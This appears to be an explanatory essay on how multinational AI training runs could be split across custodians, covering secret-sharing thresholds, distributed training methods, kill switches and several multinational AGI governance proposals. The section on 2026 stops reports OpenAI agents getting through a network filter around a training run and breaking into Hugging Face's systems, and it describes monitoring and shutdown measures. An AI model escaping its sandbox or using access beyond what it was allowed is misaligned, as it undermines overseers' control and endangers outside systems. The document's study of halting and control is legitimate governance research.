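# Multinational AI training runs: protection against seizure and the power to stop them

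## What split custody is for, and what stopping a training run involves

A multinational AI training run is a project in which several countries jointly produce one advanced AI model. Some proposals for such a project would spread its computers over data centers in several member countries, so that no single government could take over the whole project. Split custody is the general name for arrangements in which parties in different jurisdictions hold the data centers, the model or the cryptographic keys that the run needs. Each state or body that controls one of these parts is a custodian. Split custody mainly protects against theft by a partner. It also changes who can switch the run off, which governments may badly want to do if the model turns out to be dangerous halfway through.

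### What a training run consists of

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, specialised chips process a batch of text, compute how badly the model predicted it, and adjust the weights slightly to improve its predictions. They repeat this for weeks or months. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and the chips adjust the weights toward whatever behaviour scored well. Engineers measure the size of the whole training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. A frontier run is one that aims to produce a model at least as capable as the best in existence.

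Large training runs use a great deal of electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the demand of the largest runs of 2025 well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. The chips sit in data centers, large buildings with their own power feeds, cooling and network lines. These buildings are hard to hide and impossible to move.

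The model itself is easy to move. Chips fail often in a cluster of this size, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other data needed to resume. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The full checkpoint is several times larger but still easy to carry. Anyone with a recent checkpoint, the training code, the data and enough chips can continue the run somewhere else. Cutting the power to a data center therefore stops the training there but leaves the partly trained model available, unless someone also destroys or locks up the checkpoints.

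### Training at several sites

Splitting a run between buildings is hard because the chips must keep working from the same weights. The usual method is data parallelism, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data. The groups then synchronise, combining their changes so that all the copies match again. Very fast cables carry this traffic inside one building, but delays accumulate over longer distances. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Ege Erdil of the research organisation Epoch AI, who points to the fixed time needed to load and unload data at every connection, and to the speed of light in optical fibre, which is about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

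Low-communication methods avoid much of this by synchronising less often. The best known is DiLoCo. Every site starts a round with the same weights and trains its own copy for perhaps several hundred steps without contacting the others, so the copies diverge. Each site then computes how far its weights have changed since the start of the round and sends only that difference to the coordinator. The coordinator averages the differences from all sites, applies the average to the starting weights and sends out the result for the next round.

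In an invented but realistic example, the sites training the two-terabyte model above are connected at 10 gigabits per second, and each training step takes ten seconds. One full exchange takes about 27 minutes, so if the sites synchronised after every step, their chips would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. If they synchronised after every 500 steps, the chips would compute for 83 minutes and wait for 27, and engineers could avoid part of the wait by sending data during the next round of computation. Kryś and colleagues report that methods of this kind reduce synchronisation by as much as a factor of 500, which could make training possible over ordinary internet connections.

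Kryś and colleagues propose separate names for two kinds of project that use the same techniques. In distributed training, one central entity runs the job over several distant data centers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community contributes the computers and no central entity coordinates them. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect organised, though they add that no project has yet become fully decentralised. Usage elsewhere is looser, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, writes "decentralized" for what Kryś and colleagues call distributed. The distinction matters for stopping a run because a government can order a coordinator to stop, but there is no obvious way to shut down a network without one. Split custody, as its proponents imagine it, is a form of distributed training in which a joint body runs the job across a few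 large, known sites.

Several companies had already trained frontier models across more than one data center by 2025. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, and note that the distances between the sites are not public. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated, as reported by Transformer, that Microsoft alone had signed more than $10 billion in deals with fibre companies to link its data centers. Runs that crossed continents were much smaller. INTELLECT-1 had about 10 billion weights and synchronised every 38 minutes over the internet. Kryś and colleagues found that models from such projects did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, but left open whether the training method was the cause. This evidence doesn't establish that a frontier run would work at full efficiency across several countries, but it makes the idea a reasonable engineering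 bet. Reinforcement learning may be the easier stage to spread out because, as Transformer explains, it needs fewer updates between chips.

Security, however, favors fewer sites. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal. Isolation does not rule out a second site, but every extra site in an ordinary data-parallel run holds another full copy of the model and adds another long connection to guard.

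### The fear that motivates split custody

Suppose that six countries pay for a joint run and put all the chips in one of them. The host has little reason to seize the model while it is mediocre, but it has more reason if the model becomes good enough to speed up weapons research or do most of the work of designing its successor. Because the building is on the host's territory, its police can enter, its courts can order the staff to cooperate, and it can send the foreign engineers home. The other five countries have already spent their money and have only a contract to protect them.

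The leading member of a project can do something similar without sending police. If its engineers write the training code and administer the accounts, they can copy the latest checkpoint and continue the run on their own chips. Both cases are capture, in which one party or a small group gains the ability to continue the run or use the model without the others. The fear of capture is based more on what governments can do on their own soil, and how much they might gain, than on any record of seized training runs. Its probability is therefore hard to estimate, and potential members would have to decide whether to join before they could find out whether it would happen.

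Putting the data centers in several countries gives only weak protection by itself. In a data-parallel run each host has a complete copy of the model, so a host that seizes its own site gets the model as it stands, even if it loses most of the computing power for improving it. Protection requires that no site can read or use the whole model alone. A project could divide the weights between sites, but the sites would then have to exchange data far more often, and Kryś and colleagues list it as an open question whether improvements like DiLoCo's carry over to training that divides the model this way. Or it could encrypt the weights and use secret sharing, which splits a key among several holders so that a set number of shares rebuilds it and fewer reveal nothing. The chips would also have to keep the decrypted weights hidden from the building's owner, which is difficult when a hostile owner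 has physical control of the hardware.

### The levers that can stop a run

A halt can come about in six ways, and they differ in how fast they work and in what they leave behind.

The gentlest way to stop a training run is to order the operator to end it. Engineers end the job, the software saves a last checkpoint, and the chips are free for other work. This works only if the operator obeys. Cutting the power doesn't require the operator's cooperation, but data centers have batteries and usually generators, so a cut at the grid may not stop the run until the fuel runs out. The run then loses any progress made since the last checkpoint.

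If the network is cut, a run inside one building may continue for a long time because it hardly needs outside connections. A run over several sites can no longer synchronise, but each site can keep training its own copy, so the cut ends the joint project and perhaps starts several national ones.

Withheld keys work only if the design makes the chips ask for them. A key that already sits in a chip's memory is out of its owner's control, and so the system has to demand a fresh one at intervals, or at least at every restart. Chip licences, which so far are mostly a proposal, apply the same idea to the hardware: the chip would stop or slow down unless its manufacturer or a regulator renewed its permission to run. (The export licences that exist today only block the delivery of new chips. They do nothing to a run on chips that have already arrived.)

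The remaining option is physical force, from a police raid to a missile strike. It is the only one that reliably destroys equipment, but it does not destroy checkpoints copied elsewhere.

| Lever | Who holds it when the run sits in one country | Who holds it when the run sits in several |
|---|---|---|
| Order to the operator | The operator's management, and the host government through its laws | The joint operator, and the government of the country where it is based; other hosts can give orders only to staff at their own site |
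| Power | The host government and its grid company | Each host, for its own site |
| Network | The host government and the telecom companies, with little effect on the run | Each host, and any state that controls a cable between the sites |
| Withheld keys | The operator, unless it has given shares to outsiders | The custodians, in whatever number the key scheme requires |
| Chip licences | The issuer of the licences, probably the chip designer or its home government | The same issuer, wherever the chips are |
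| Physical force | The host's police and army; an outsider must attack one state | Each host at its own site; an outsider may have to attack several states |

When a training run sits in one country, that country's government has nearly all the power over it, and this is the government the other members fear. Its police can shut the building or keep it running for their own side. Spreading the sites across countries ends that monopoly but does not by itself prevent seizure. If three equal sites each hold a full copy of the model, any host could take it, and no host could stop the run alone, because the other two sites could continue at roughly two-thirds of the speed. A key scheme that requires every custodian's cooperation has the opposite effect, since no custodian can take the run alone and any of them can end it. The number of custodians whose cooperation a run needs therefore determines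 both who can capture it and who can halt it.

Two means of control over a run depend less than the others on where the machines are. One is chip licences, which the issuer still controls wherever the run moves. The other is authority over the joint operator. If its head office and engineers are in one country, that country's government may be able to stop the whole run or take it over with a single order, however many countries host the machines.

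An outside government also has to find a run before stopping it. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that spreading a run out does not hide it much at this scale, because only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough computing power.

### How a stop works when one company decides

The stops of 2026 were all of the gentle kind. On September 20, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) got through a gap in the network filter around an OpenAI training run and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the incident report quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). Inference means running a model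 rather than training it. OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model involved.

OpenAI also set its own terms for restarting, and nobody outside the company appears to have had a vote on the decision. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments and repaired the flaws they found. It also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting after 11 days, on October 1 (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the company's statement about the restart to October 23, about three weeks later. Earlier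 in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found other weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

A single operator can halt activity quickly. After an earlier incident in July, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing in its monitoring. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If both deadlines are met, the activity stops within about an hour of the first suspicion. The monitoring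 adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

A "pause" may cover only some of a developer's training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement in August that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, while smaller training and evaluations continued. A government negotiating a halt with a foreign operator would want to know which runs would be stopped or delayed, and for how long.

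Anthropic's stop was different because the run had not begun. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). In a passage that *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces, he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay uses up between a tenth and a quarter of the lead over China. Smaller-scale research continued, UA.News reports, and will make up part of the lost time. The delay was still in force in early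 December, and Amodei said the company would extend it if the safety work had not gone far enough by January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Stopping is cleanest before a run starts, because there is no half-finished checkpoint for anyone to steal or restart.

Neither company wants to rely on this kind of restraint for long. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants a law that could block the training of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have kept up. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders asked for common standards so that careful companies do not lose out to hasty ones. For now the decisions are voluntary, rivals can carry on, and no global authority can impose a halt, as Business Standard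 observes. The American government could presumably find a way to compel a company on its own territory to stop, but it has shown no wish to. President Trump said in September that the United States is not going to be "putting on brakes" (quoted in Condon).

In each of these cases, though, the machines stopped when somebody gave the order. One management controlled the code, the checkpoints and the staff at every site, so no partner abroad could keep the run going against its wishes. Split custody would deliberately remove that single point of control, because whoever has it can also take the model. Removing it may also make the run hard to stop.

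## How many sites a run needs decides who can take it and who can stop it

Suppose that n custodians each hold one part of a training run, and that the run continues as long as at least k of them cooperate. Any k custodians who agree can capture the run, because they can continue it without the others. Stopping the run by withdrawing takes n − k + 1 custodians, because if only n − k leave, the remaining k can continue. The number k is the run threshold, and n − k + 1 is the halt quorum.

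With nine custodians, the possibilities look like this:

| Run threshold | Smallest group that can capture the run | Smallest group that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | All nine | Any one |
| 6 of 9 | Any six | Any four |
| 5 of 9 | Any five | Any five |
| 1 of 9 | Any one | All nine |

A threshold of one is full replication, in which every site has the whole model and can carry on alone.

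The two group sizes in each row add up to ten, one more than the number of custodians, so raising the threshold makes capture harder and halting easier. Among governments that hold a part of the run, the two aims do not conflict, because a high threshold serves both, whereas full replication serves neither.

A high threshold makes a run fragile. Suppose that each custodian is unavailable 5 percent of the time, because of a power failure, a lawsuit or a change of government, and that these outages are independent. A run that needs all nine custodians would be down 37 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 percent for a run that needs any six. A custodian that can stop the run by refusing to take part can also demand concessions from the others. Thresholds of six or seven avoid most of this fragility and still require a large coalition for capture, so they look like a better starting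 point than unanimity.

### Secret sharing and quorums

The k-of-n rule comes from cryptography. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead gives each person one short number.

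With a threshold of two, the person who sets up the scheme picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each holder one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret. One point doesn't narrow down the secret, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. For a threshold of six, the scheme replaces the line with a polynomial of degree five, which takes at least six points to determine. Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that every possible secret is equally likely to someone who holds too few points.

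Shamir also described the trade-off in split custody. Keeping copies of a key in several places protects against accidents but makes betrayal easier. Requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto that can paralyse the group. A threshold in between lets a large enough majority take an action and gives "any sufficiently large minority the power to block it". For a robust scheme, he suggested requiring a bare majority, which would be five shares out of nine. The key could then be recovered even if four shares were destroyed, and it would stay secret even if thieves got four of the remaining five.

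Designers of databases that run on several machines use a related idea, the quorum system. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) defines it as a family of groups in which any two overlap, with majorities as the simplest example. In a training run, this overlap can prevent rival continuations. If four of nine custodians were enough, two separate blocs of four could each continue the run, and a political quarrel could end with two models. With a threshold of five or more, any two groups large enough to continue share at least one member, and that member can refuse to support more than one.

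*The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems*, by Malkhi, Reiter and Wool, generalizes the halt quorum to a transversal, which is a set with at least one member in every quorum. If every member of a transversal withdraws, no quorum is complete and nothing can proceed. For a k-of-n rule, the smallest transversal has n − k + 1 members, as above, but the definition also covers arrangements that a single k can't describe.

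The simple model assumes that a custodian either cooperates or withdraws, but a custodian could also cheat, for instance by telling partners different things about which checkpoint is current or whether the members have ordered a halt. Malkhi and colleagues show that if up to b members may be dishonest, any two quorums must overlap in at least 2b + 1 members so that the honest ones can outvote the dishonest ones. The honest members must also be able to form a quorum if the dishonest ones refuse to take part. For nine custodians, a threshold of seven is best by this test because it tolerates two dishonest members. Thresholds of six and eight each tolerate one, and unanimity tolerates none, because a single member can block everything.

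### Full copies or separate pieces

Cryptographers can set k to whatever number the members want, but engineers who care mainly about keeping chips busy push it toward one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's successor to DiLoCo, in which each group of chips, called a learner, still trains a full copy of the model. The coordinator, called the synchroniser, must hear from a minimum quorum of learners before it proceeds, and by default that quorum is one.

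Their tests show why a designer would choose that default. With eight learners on two kinds of chip running at different speeds, the hardware did useful work 84 percent of the time when every merge waited for all eight. With a quorum of one and a short grace period for stragglers, the figure was 100 percent, and the model scored about as well. They also simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. The eight-learner system still did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a conventional run. The tests used models of at most nine billion weights and at most thousands of real chips. But it is clear enough that a system built this way would keep training after a government left, just as it does after a hardware failure.

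The alternative is to give each site a different piece of the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) uses pipeline parallelism, in which each participant holds a consecutive block of the model's layers and passes its results to the holder of the next block, so no participant has all the weights. If nine sites each held a different block, the run threshold would be nine. Kryś and colleagues had left open whether low-communication methods would work for a divided model. Long and colleagues now call the approach "well established", citing newer compression methods and a public run, but they cite no frontier-scale example.

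Losing a site in such a pipeline means losing a block, so Long and colleagues keep several replicas of each one. Suppose the nine sites hold three blocks, with three copies of each. Three custodians can then capture the run if they hold different blocks. Three can also stop it, but only if they all hold the same block. Six could withdraw without stopping the run if the remaining three had a copy of each block between them. This is worse on both counts than a six-of-nine key, with which capturing the run takes six custodians and any four can stop it.

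A piece of a model also reveals more than a share of a key does. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) studied how much training someone who holds part of a model needs to restore its original performance. The amount depended more on the type and location of the missing weights than on their number. Reinforcement learning models were harder to complete than image classifiers. A group one member short of the threshold k therefore doesn't have the whole model, but it may be able to rebuild it with less training than starting from scratch would take.

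Long and colleagues try to stop a participant from getting around that limit by collecting the blocks one after another. At intervals, neighbouring holders multiply their weights by a random matrix and its inverse, respectively. The two cancel out when both blocks come from the same moment, so the model works as before, but blocks taken at different moments no longer fit together. The method added only 1.6 percent to training time. In a test on a model with a billion weights, repairing a mismatched set took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train from scratch. That falls short of the stricter standard in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which requires extraction to take more computation than a fresh training run.

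These results apply only partly to a project between states. Long and colleagues assume that an attacker controls a tiny fraction of the computers and can hide behind new names, and they ran all their tests in simulations on single machines. In a project of nine governments, each knows who the others are, but each may hold a ninth of the system, and three allies may together hold a third. The random matrices would be most useful against espionage, because a spy service would have to steal every block at nearly the same time. Shamir's scheme allows a similar defence in which members regularly replace their shares with new ones for the same secret, so that stolen old shares cannot be combined with new ones.

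### Where the two aims really conflict

An outside enforcer is a government that wants the run stopped but controls no part of it. Because it has nothing to withhold, it must persuade or force enough custodians to withdraw, or attack their sites. The halt quorum is the number of custodians it must stop. If the run sat in one country, the enforcer would have to succeed against that country's government. Under a unanimous scheme, it can stop the run by succeeding against any one of nine governments, so its position may be better than with a single country. With a six-of-nine threshold it has to succeed against four governments, and with full replication against all nine.

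The members choose the threshold, however, and they have reasons to choose one that makes the run harder for the outsider to stop. Losing a site to foreign pressure has the same effect on the run as losing it to a fire, so whatever the members do to survive accidents also protects the run from outsiders. Members who fear only each other would favour a threshold near nine, but members who also fear a hostile power would want a lower threshold and spare sites, which would make the run harder to stop but easier for a partner to capture. This trade-off is the most serious conflict between preventing capture and permitting a halt.

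Spare sites also weaken the custodians' power to stop the run. A run with nine custodians and a threshold of nine stops if any one of them leaves. If three reserves are added, each with a share of the key, and the threshold stays at nine, four of the twelve custodians must leave before the run stops, so no original member can stop it alone. Shamir's scheme allows shares to be added without changing the existing ones, but computing a new share requires as many existing shares as the threshold, unless whoever set up the scheme kept the original polynomial. If nobody kept it, each member of a unanimous scheme can block new shares by withholding its own.

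Adding reserve sites is even easier where each site holds a full copy. Douillard and colleagues added learners in the middle of a run, and the new learners received the current state from their peers. The system started with four learners, grew at times to sixteen, and finished the same amount of computation in 62 percent of the time. They intended this to make use of idle chips, but a coordinator could use the same procedure to replace a government's sites after it withdraws.

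Sometimes a withdrawal only slows the run. If nine equal sites have 90 days of work left and four of them leave, the other five can finish in about 162 days, ignoring any loss of efficiency. The 72-day delay has some value, since Anthropic's voluntary postponement of its next model was only six weeks. But the governments that left cannot extend the delay, and each still has a full copy of the model it could keep training. A custodian should count its withdrawal as a halt only if the remaining sites cannot continue the run at any speed.

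An outsider could receive a share of control over a run without hosting any machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews two mechanisms that could allow this: renewable chip licences, and a rule that a large run can begin only when every required party has signed for it. Whoever issues a weekly licence can still stop the run in its third month by refusing to renew it, whereas a party that only signs at the start cannot. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips whose rules could be set by anyone from their owner to a quorum of states. Its companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), notes that a data center could evade a new rule by declining to install it. Expiring licences close that gap, and they can be delivered to the chips by any channel, so even a site without an internet connection could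 be covered. A government that issues them is effectively a custodian. The project's members would have to agree to this, and they probably wouldn't if they had formed the project to outrun that government.

### Unequal shares and separate thresholds

Real custodians would not be equal. Shamir's scheme can reflect this by giving some holders more than one share. In his example, a company's president can sign a cheque alone, but it takes three ordinary executives to sign one without him. Suppose that one leading country receives four shares, eight partners receive one each, and the run needs nine of the twelve. The leader can stop the run alone, since the partners have only eight shares. Any four partners can also stop it together. To capture the run, the leader needs five partners, and the partners cannot capture it without the leader. Compared with a plain six-of-nine rule, this gives the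 strongest member a veto without making it any easier for that member to take the model.

The distribution of chips can be quite different from the distribution of shares. A country with half the chips and a full copy of the model can continue training at half speed, whatever the voting rules are. A very small site can have a veto if it holds something indispensable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers such an arrangement for inference, in which one internationally monitored data center would perform a small but crucial part of the computation, such as a single layer, while the rest ran elsewhere.

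A project can also set one threshold for reading the weights and another for keeping the machines running. For example, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a proposed project in which nine founding countries would build AI that could do essentially all economically useful work. Half of the computing power would be in the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require at least six of the nine founders. The leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches in the data centers.

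If any one leader may use those switches alone, one founder can halt the joint data centers, but it takes six to obtain the weights. The United States could then seize half of the chips and still need five partners to read the model. But a single founder's kill switch would not stop six others who had decrypted the weights and moved them to their own chips. A founder that wants to stop training at the joint sites and also prevent the model's use needs three allies to block decryption.

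The thresholds can change again when training ends. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a joint project with good enough security could transfer the finished weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country. Each country would then have the complete model, and unless something else restrained its use, the threshold for using it would be one country, however carefully the project had divided control during the run.

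### Weights that must be readable during training

Encryption does not protect the weights while ordinary chips are computing with them. A project might use a nine-of-nine key, which decrypts the model only when all nine key holders take part, but in a data-parallel run the chips at each of nine sites would then hold the decrypted model in memory. Any host that can read the memory of its own chips could take the model without the other key holders.

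A break in hardware security can undo both advantages of a high threshold, which are that the run is hard to seize and easy to stop. One custodian can still stop the joint run by refusing to renew its share of the key, but this doesn't stop a thief, who has readable weights and needs no key.

Hardware designers try to prevent this with trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that are meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that weights leave a protected chip only in encrypted form, possibly so that only certain other chips can decrypt them. This would stop a host from copying the model onto ordinary machines, as long as the protection works. But according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), even the most advanced deployments depend on dozens of components, and compromising any one of them can expose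 the weights. A host government could spend months attacking those components in its own building, with no outsider watching.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a cryptographic method that splits each weight into shares, which the parties compute on together without anyone seeing the weight itself. Long and colleagues reject such methods because their overhead is prohibitive at scale. For a frontier run, dividing the model into blocks and protecting the chips seems more practical. A host that broke the protection would then get only one block of the model.

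### The coordinator and the governments behind the sites

The synchroniser in Google's system runs on ordinary processors and needs far less computing power than any learner, but it maintains the current version of the whole model. A country that hosts it can therefore copy the model without access to any of the training sites. That country can also stop the merging, but the learners do not wait for the synchroniser, so they would go on training separately, each with its own full copy. Because the synchroniser is small, the remaining members could probably build another and resume merging.

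Kryś and colleagues distinguish this algorithmic centralisation, where all updates pass through one server, from operational centralisation, where one organisation assigns the work and monitors the machines. A project could spread the updates across several servers and still have one organisation running operations. In either case, if the run can't continue without a coordinator, that coordinator is a one-member transversal, and its host has a veto that the official k of n doesn't show. The safest coordinator for the members would be able to pause the work but never hold readable weights, because seizing it would then stop the run without giving anyone the model.

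The count also treats each government as one decision-maker. Malkhi and colleagues analyze quorum systems nested inside one another. If the run needs six of nine governments, and using each government's share requires two of its three officials, continuing takes at least twelve officials. Stopping takes at least eight, two in each of four countries. Requiring two officials makes it harder for one corrupt or frightened official to hand over a country's share.

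Alliances have the opposite effect. If five of the nine governments depend on a sixth for their defence, a six-of-nine threshold may give the other three very little protection, because the sixth can easily assemble the whole coalition. Allied governments may also withdraw together, so four departures can be far more likely than the outage estimate above suggests, since it treats failures as independent.

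## Who may halt development under the proposals for a multinational AGI project

Five plans for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any paid work a person can do, would bring several governments or their investors into one project. Forethought's plan, which William MacAskill designed, is for a nine-country project. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would leave the work to a private company, sell its shares around the world and put its data centers in several countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) would have middle powers pool their chips and researchers in a few core facilities. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would put all advanced AI research in a single secure facility and ban it everywhere else. The Multi-Sovereign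 AI Deterrence Strategy (2026) would gather the chips in a handful of remote sites and give many governments the means to shut them down.

Each plan is fairly clear about where the chips should be, but most are much less detailed about how a halt would work. A halt requires someone entitled to order it, a rule for how many must agree, and someone who can make the machines stop.

### The vote in Intelsat for AGI

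MacAskill's plan, which Forethought published in January 2026 as unfinished work, is called Intelsat for AGI. Intelsat was the consortium of governments that built a global network of communications satellites. According to Bostrom, its members were shareholders and voted roughly in proportion to their investment in the system and their use of it. The United States dominated at first, and other countries gained influence later.

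MacAskill's proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share secret intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join later.

The ability to stop is one of his main reasons for wanting the project. A project with no close rival could slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken, and he thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. He wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that the project gets far enough ahead to be able to slow down for safety. He would accept AGI arriving earlier if its developers were better able to stop and start.

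MacAskill never says who would decide on a pause. Votes are allocated by equity, with 52 percent going to the United States and 15 percent split among the other eight founders. He reserves 10 percent for all countries in good standing, meaning mainly those that haven't trained very large models without permission, and puts the remaining 23 percent up for sale. Most decisions take a simple majority, and major decisions take two-thirds. His draft treaty lists the major decisions, including the choice of the company that builds the AI, the principles the AI must follow, the deployment of a model and the release of its weights. The list doesn't include halting a training run, so a simple majority would seem to be enough, and the United States has one by itself.

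This reading is uncertain because MacAskill writes that major decisions "include" those on the list, so the list may be incomplete. One listed item, enforcement of the project's agreements, might also cover a halt ordered because the contractor had broken a safety rule. The draft also requires a responsible scaling policy, which a supermajority must approve. Such policies normally commit developers to stricter safeguards for more capable models, and this one could specify in advance when training has to stop. Members would then vote on the conditions before the run began, but the draft does not assign anyone to judge whether they had been met.

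If a halt did count as a major decision, MacAskill's summary would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but his draft treaty would require only two-thirds of the votes.

The difference could matter a great deal, because companies and individuals may buy shares but cannot vote them. If they bought all of the 23 percent for sale, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes. The American 52 percent would then be 67.5 percent of the votes cast, just over two-thirds, and the United States could pass major decisions alone. Under the summary's rule, it would still need five other founders to agree. MacAskill may intend to fix the American vote at 52 percent, as the summary suggests, but the draft treaty doesn't do so.

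The United States can block a halt under any of these rules, because the other members together hold at most 48 percent of the vote. Moving halts onto the list of major decisions would make it harder for the United States to stop a run, without helping partners stop one that it wants to continue. To gain real influence, the partners would need a rule that required the larger vote to continue a run.

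The rules for outside projects have a similar gap. Members may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside the joint project only if the project approves, and only under oversight meant to ensure that the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. Approval isn't on the list of major decisions either, so the United States could use its votes to approve a large run of its own, and a halt to the joint run would not stop that run. If the oversight worked, it would limit what that model could do.

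### Who holds the switch

Outvoted partners would have to rely on technical controls, above all the kill switches in the data centers. MacAskill proposed these specifically to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centers once AGI exists, but they could also stop a training run that has become dangerous.

MacAskill does not say whether one leader could use the switches alone. A switch meant to stop the United States cannot require American consent, so the number of leaders needed must be between one and eight. If one is enough, a single partner such as New Zealand could shut down every data center in the project, including those on American soil. Requiring all eight partners to agree would let the United States prevent a shutdown with the support of just one of them.

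A more basic problem is that the draft treaty omits both the kill switches and the encrypted weights that six founders must agree to unlock. These appear only in the summary. A government that signed the current draft would get only a minority vote and, if it hosted some of the chips, whatever control it had over the buildings on its territory.

MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject the switches anyway. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he describes a milder version that Lukas Finnveden suggested. Each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own share at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement.

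This would be a much weaker power. Suppose the eight partners owned half the chips in equal shares. One partner could destroy about 6 percent of the project's computing power, and all eight together could destroy half. The Americans could then continue at roughly half speed if they had a readable copy of the weights. A partner could slow the run only by destroying its own investment, and that might not be enough to stop it.

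A kill switch also has to work when the host wants it to fail. Guards at an American data center could keep a foreign official away from a button, and engineers could cut the connection to a remote one. To get around this, Bostrom suggests that several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to data centers in the United States, which would operate only while enough messages arrive. If the host cut the connection, the data centers would stop.

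In his example, any two-thirds of the countries can stop the data centers. With nine keyholders, the machines would need messages from at least four to keep running, so six would have to withhold theirs to force a halt. The host could then prevent the halt only by altering the hardware or software so that it no longer checks for messages.

Bostrom means this system to protect investors. Foreign governments would stop the machines if the United States tried to nationalise the company or seize their investments, and would allow a restart once satisfied that their contractual rights were safe. Neither he nor MacAskill designed a switch for the harder case, in which everybody has kept the agreement but members disagree about whether the model is becoming dangerous. The same hardware could work in that case, but the number of countries needed to stop the machines might have to be quite different,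 because six governments that agree about a breach of contract may not agree about an ambiguous safety test.

### A minority that can switch off the chips

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. A new International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would concentrate most of the world's frontier chips in a few monitored sites, starting with the largest existing training centers and merging them over time. Research above a certain amount of computation would be legal only at these sites, and the limit would fall as better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips.

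The organisation is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which put key industries of recently warring countries under a common executive. Its executive would have wide powers at first, but national governments could check it and a parliament could dismiss it.

Several parties could halt AI development under this plan:

- The organisation could pause progress if it couldn't make the systems safe. It could also punish a violation by cutting a state off from the best models, then from all advanced models, and finally from the chips. Harsher measures would need more votes.
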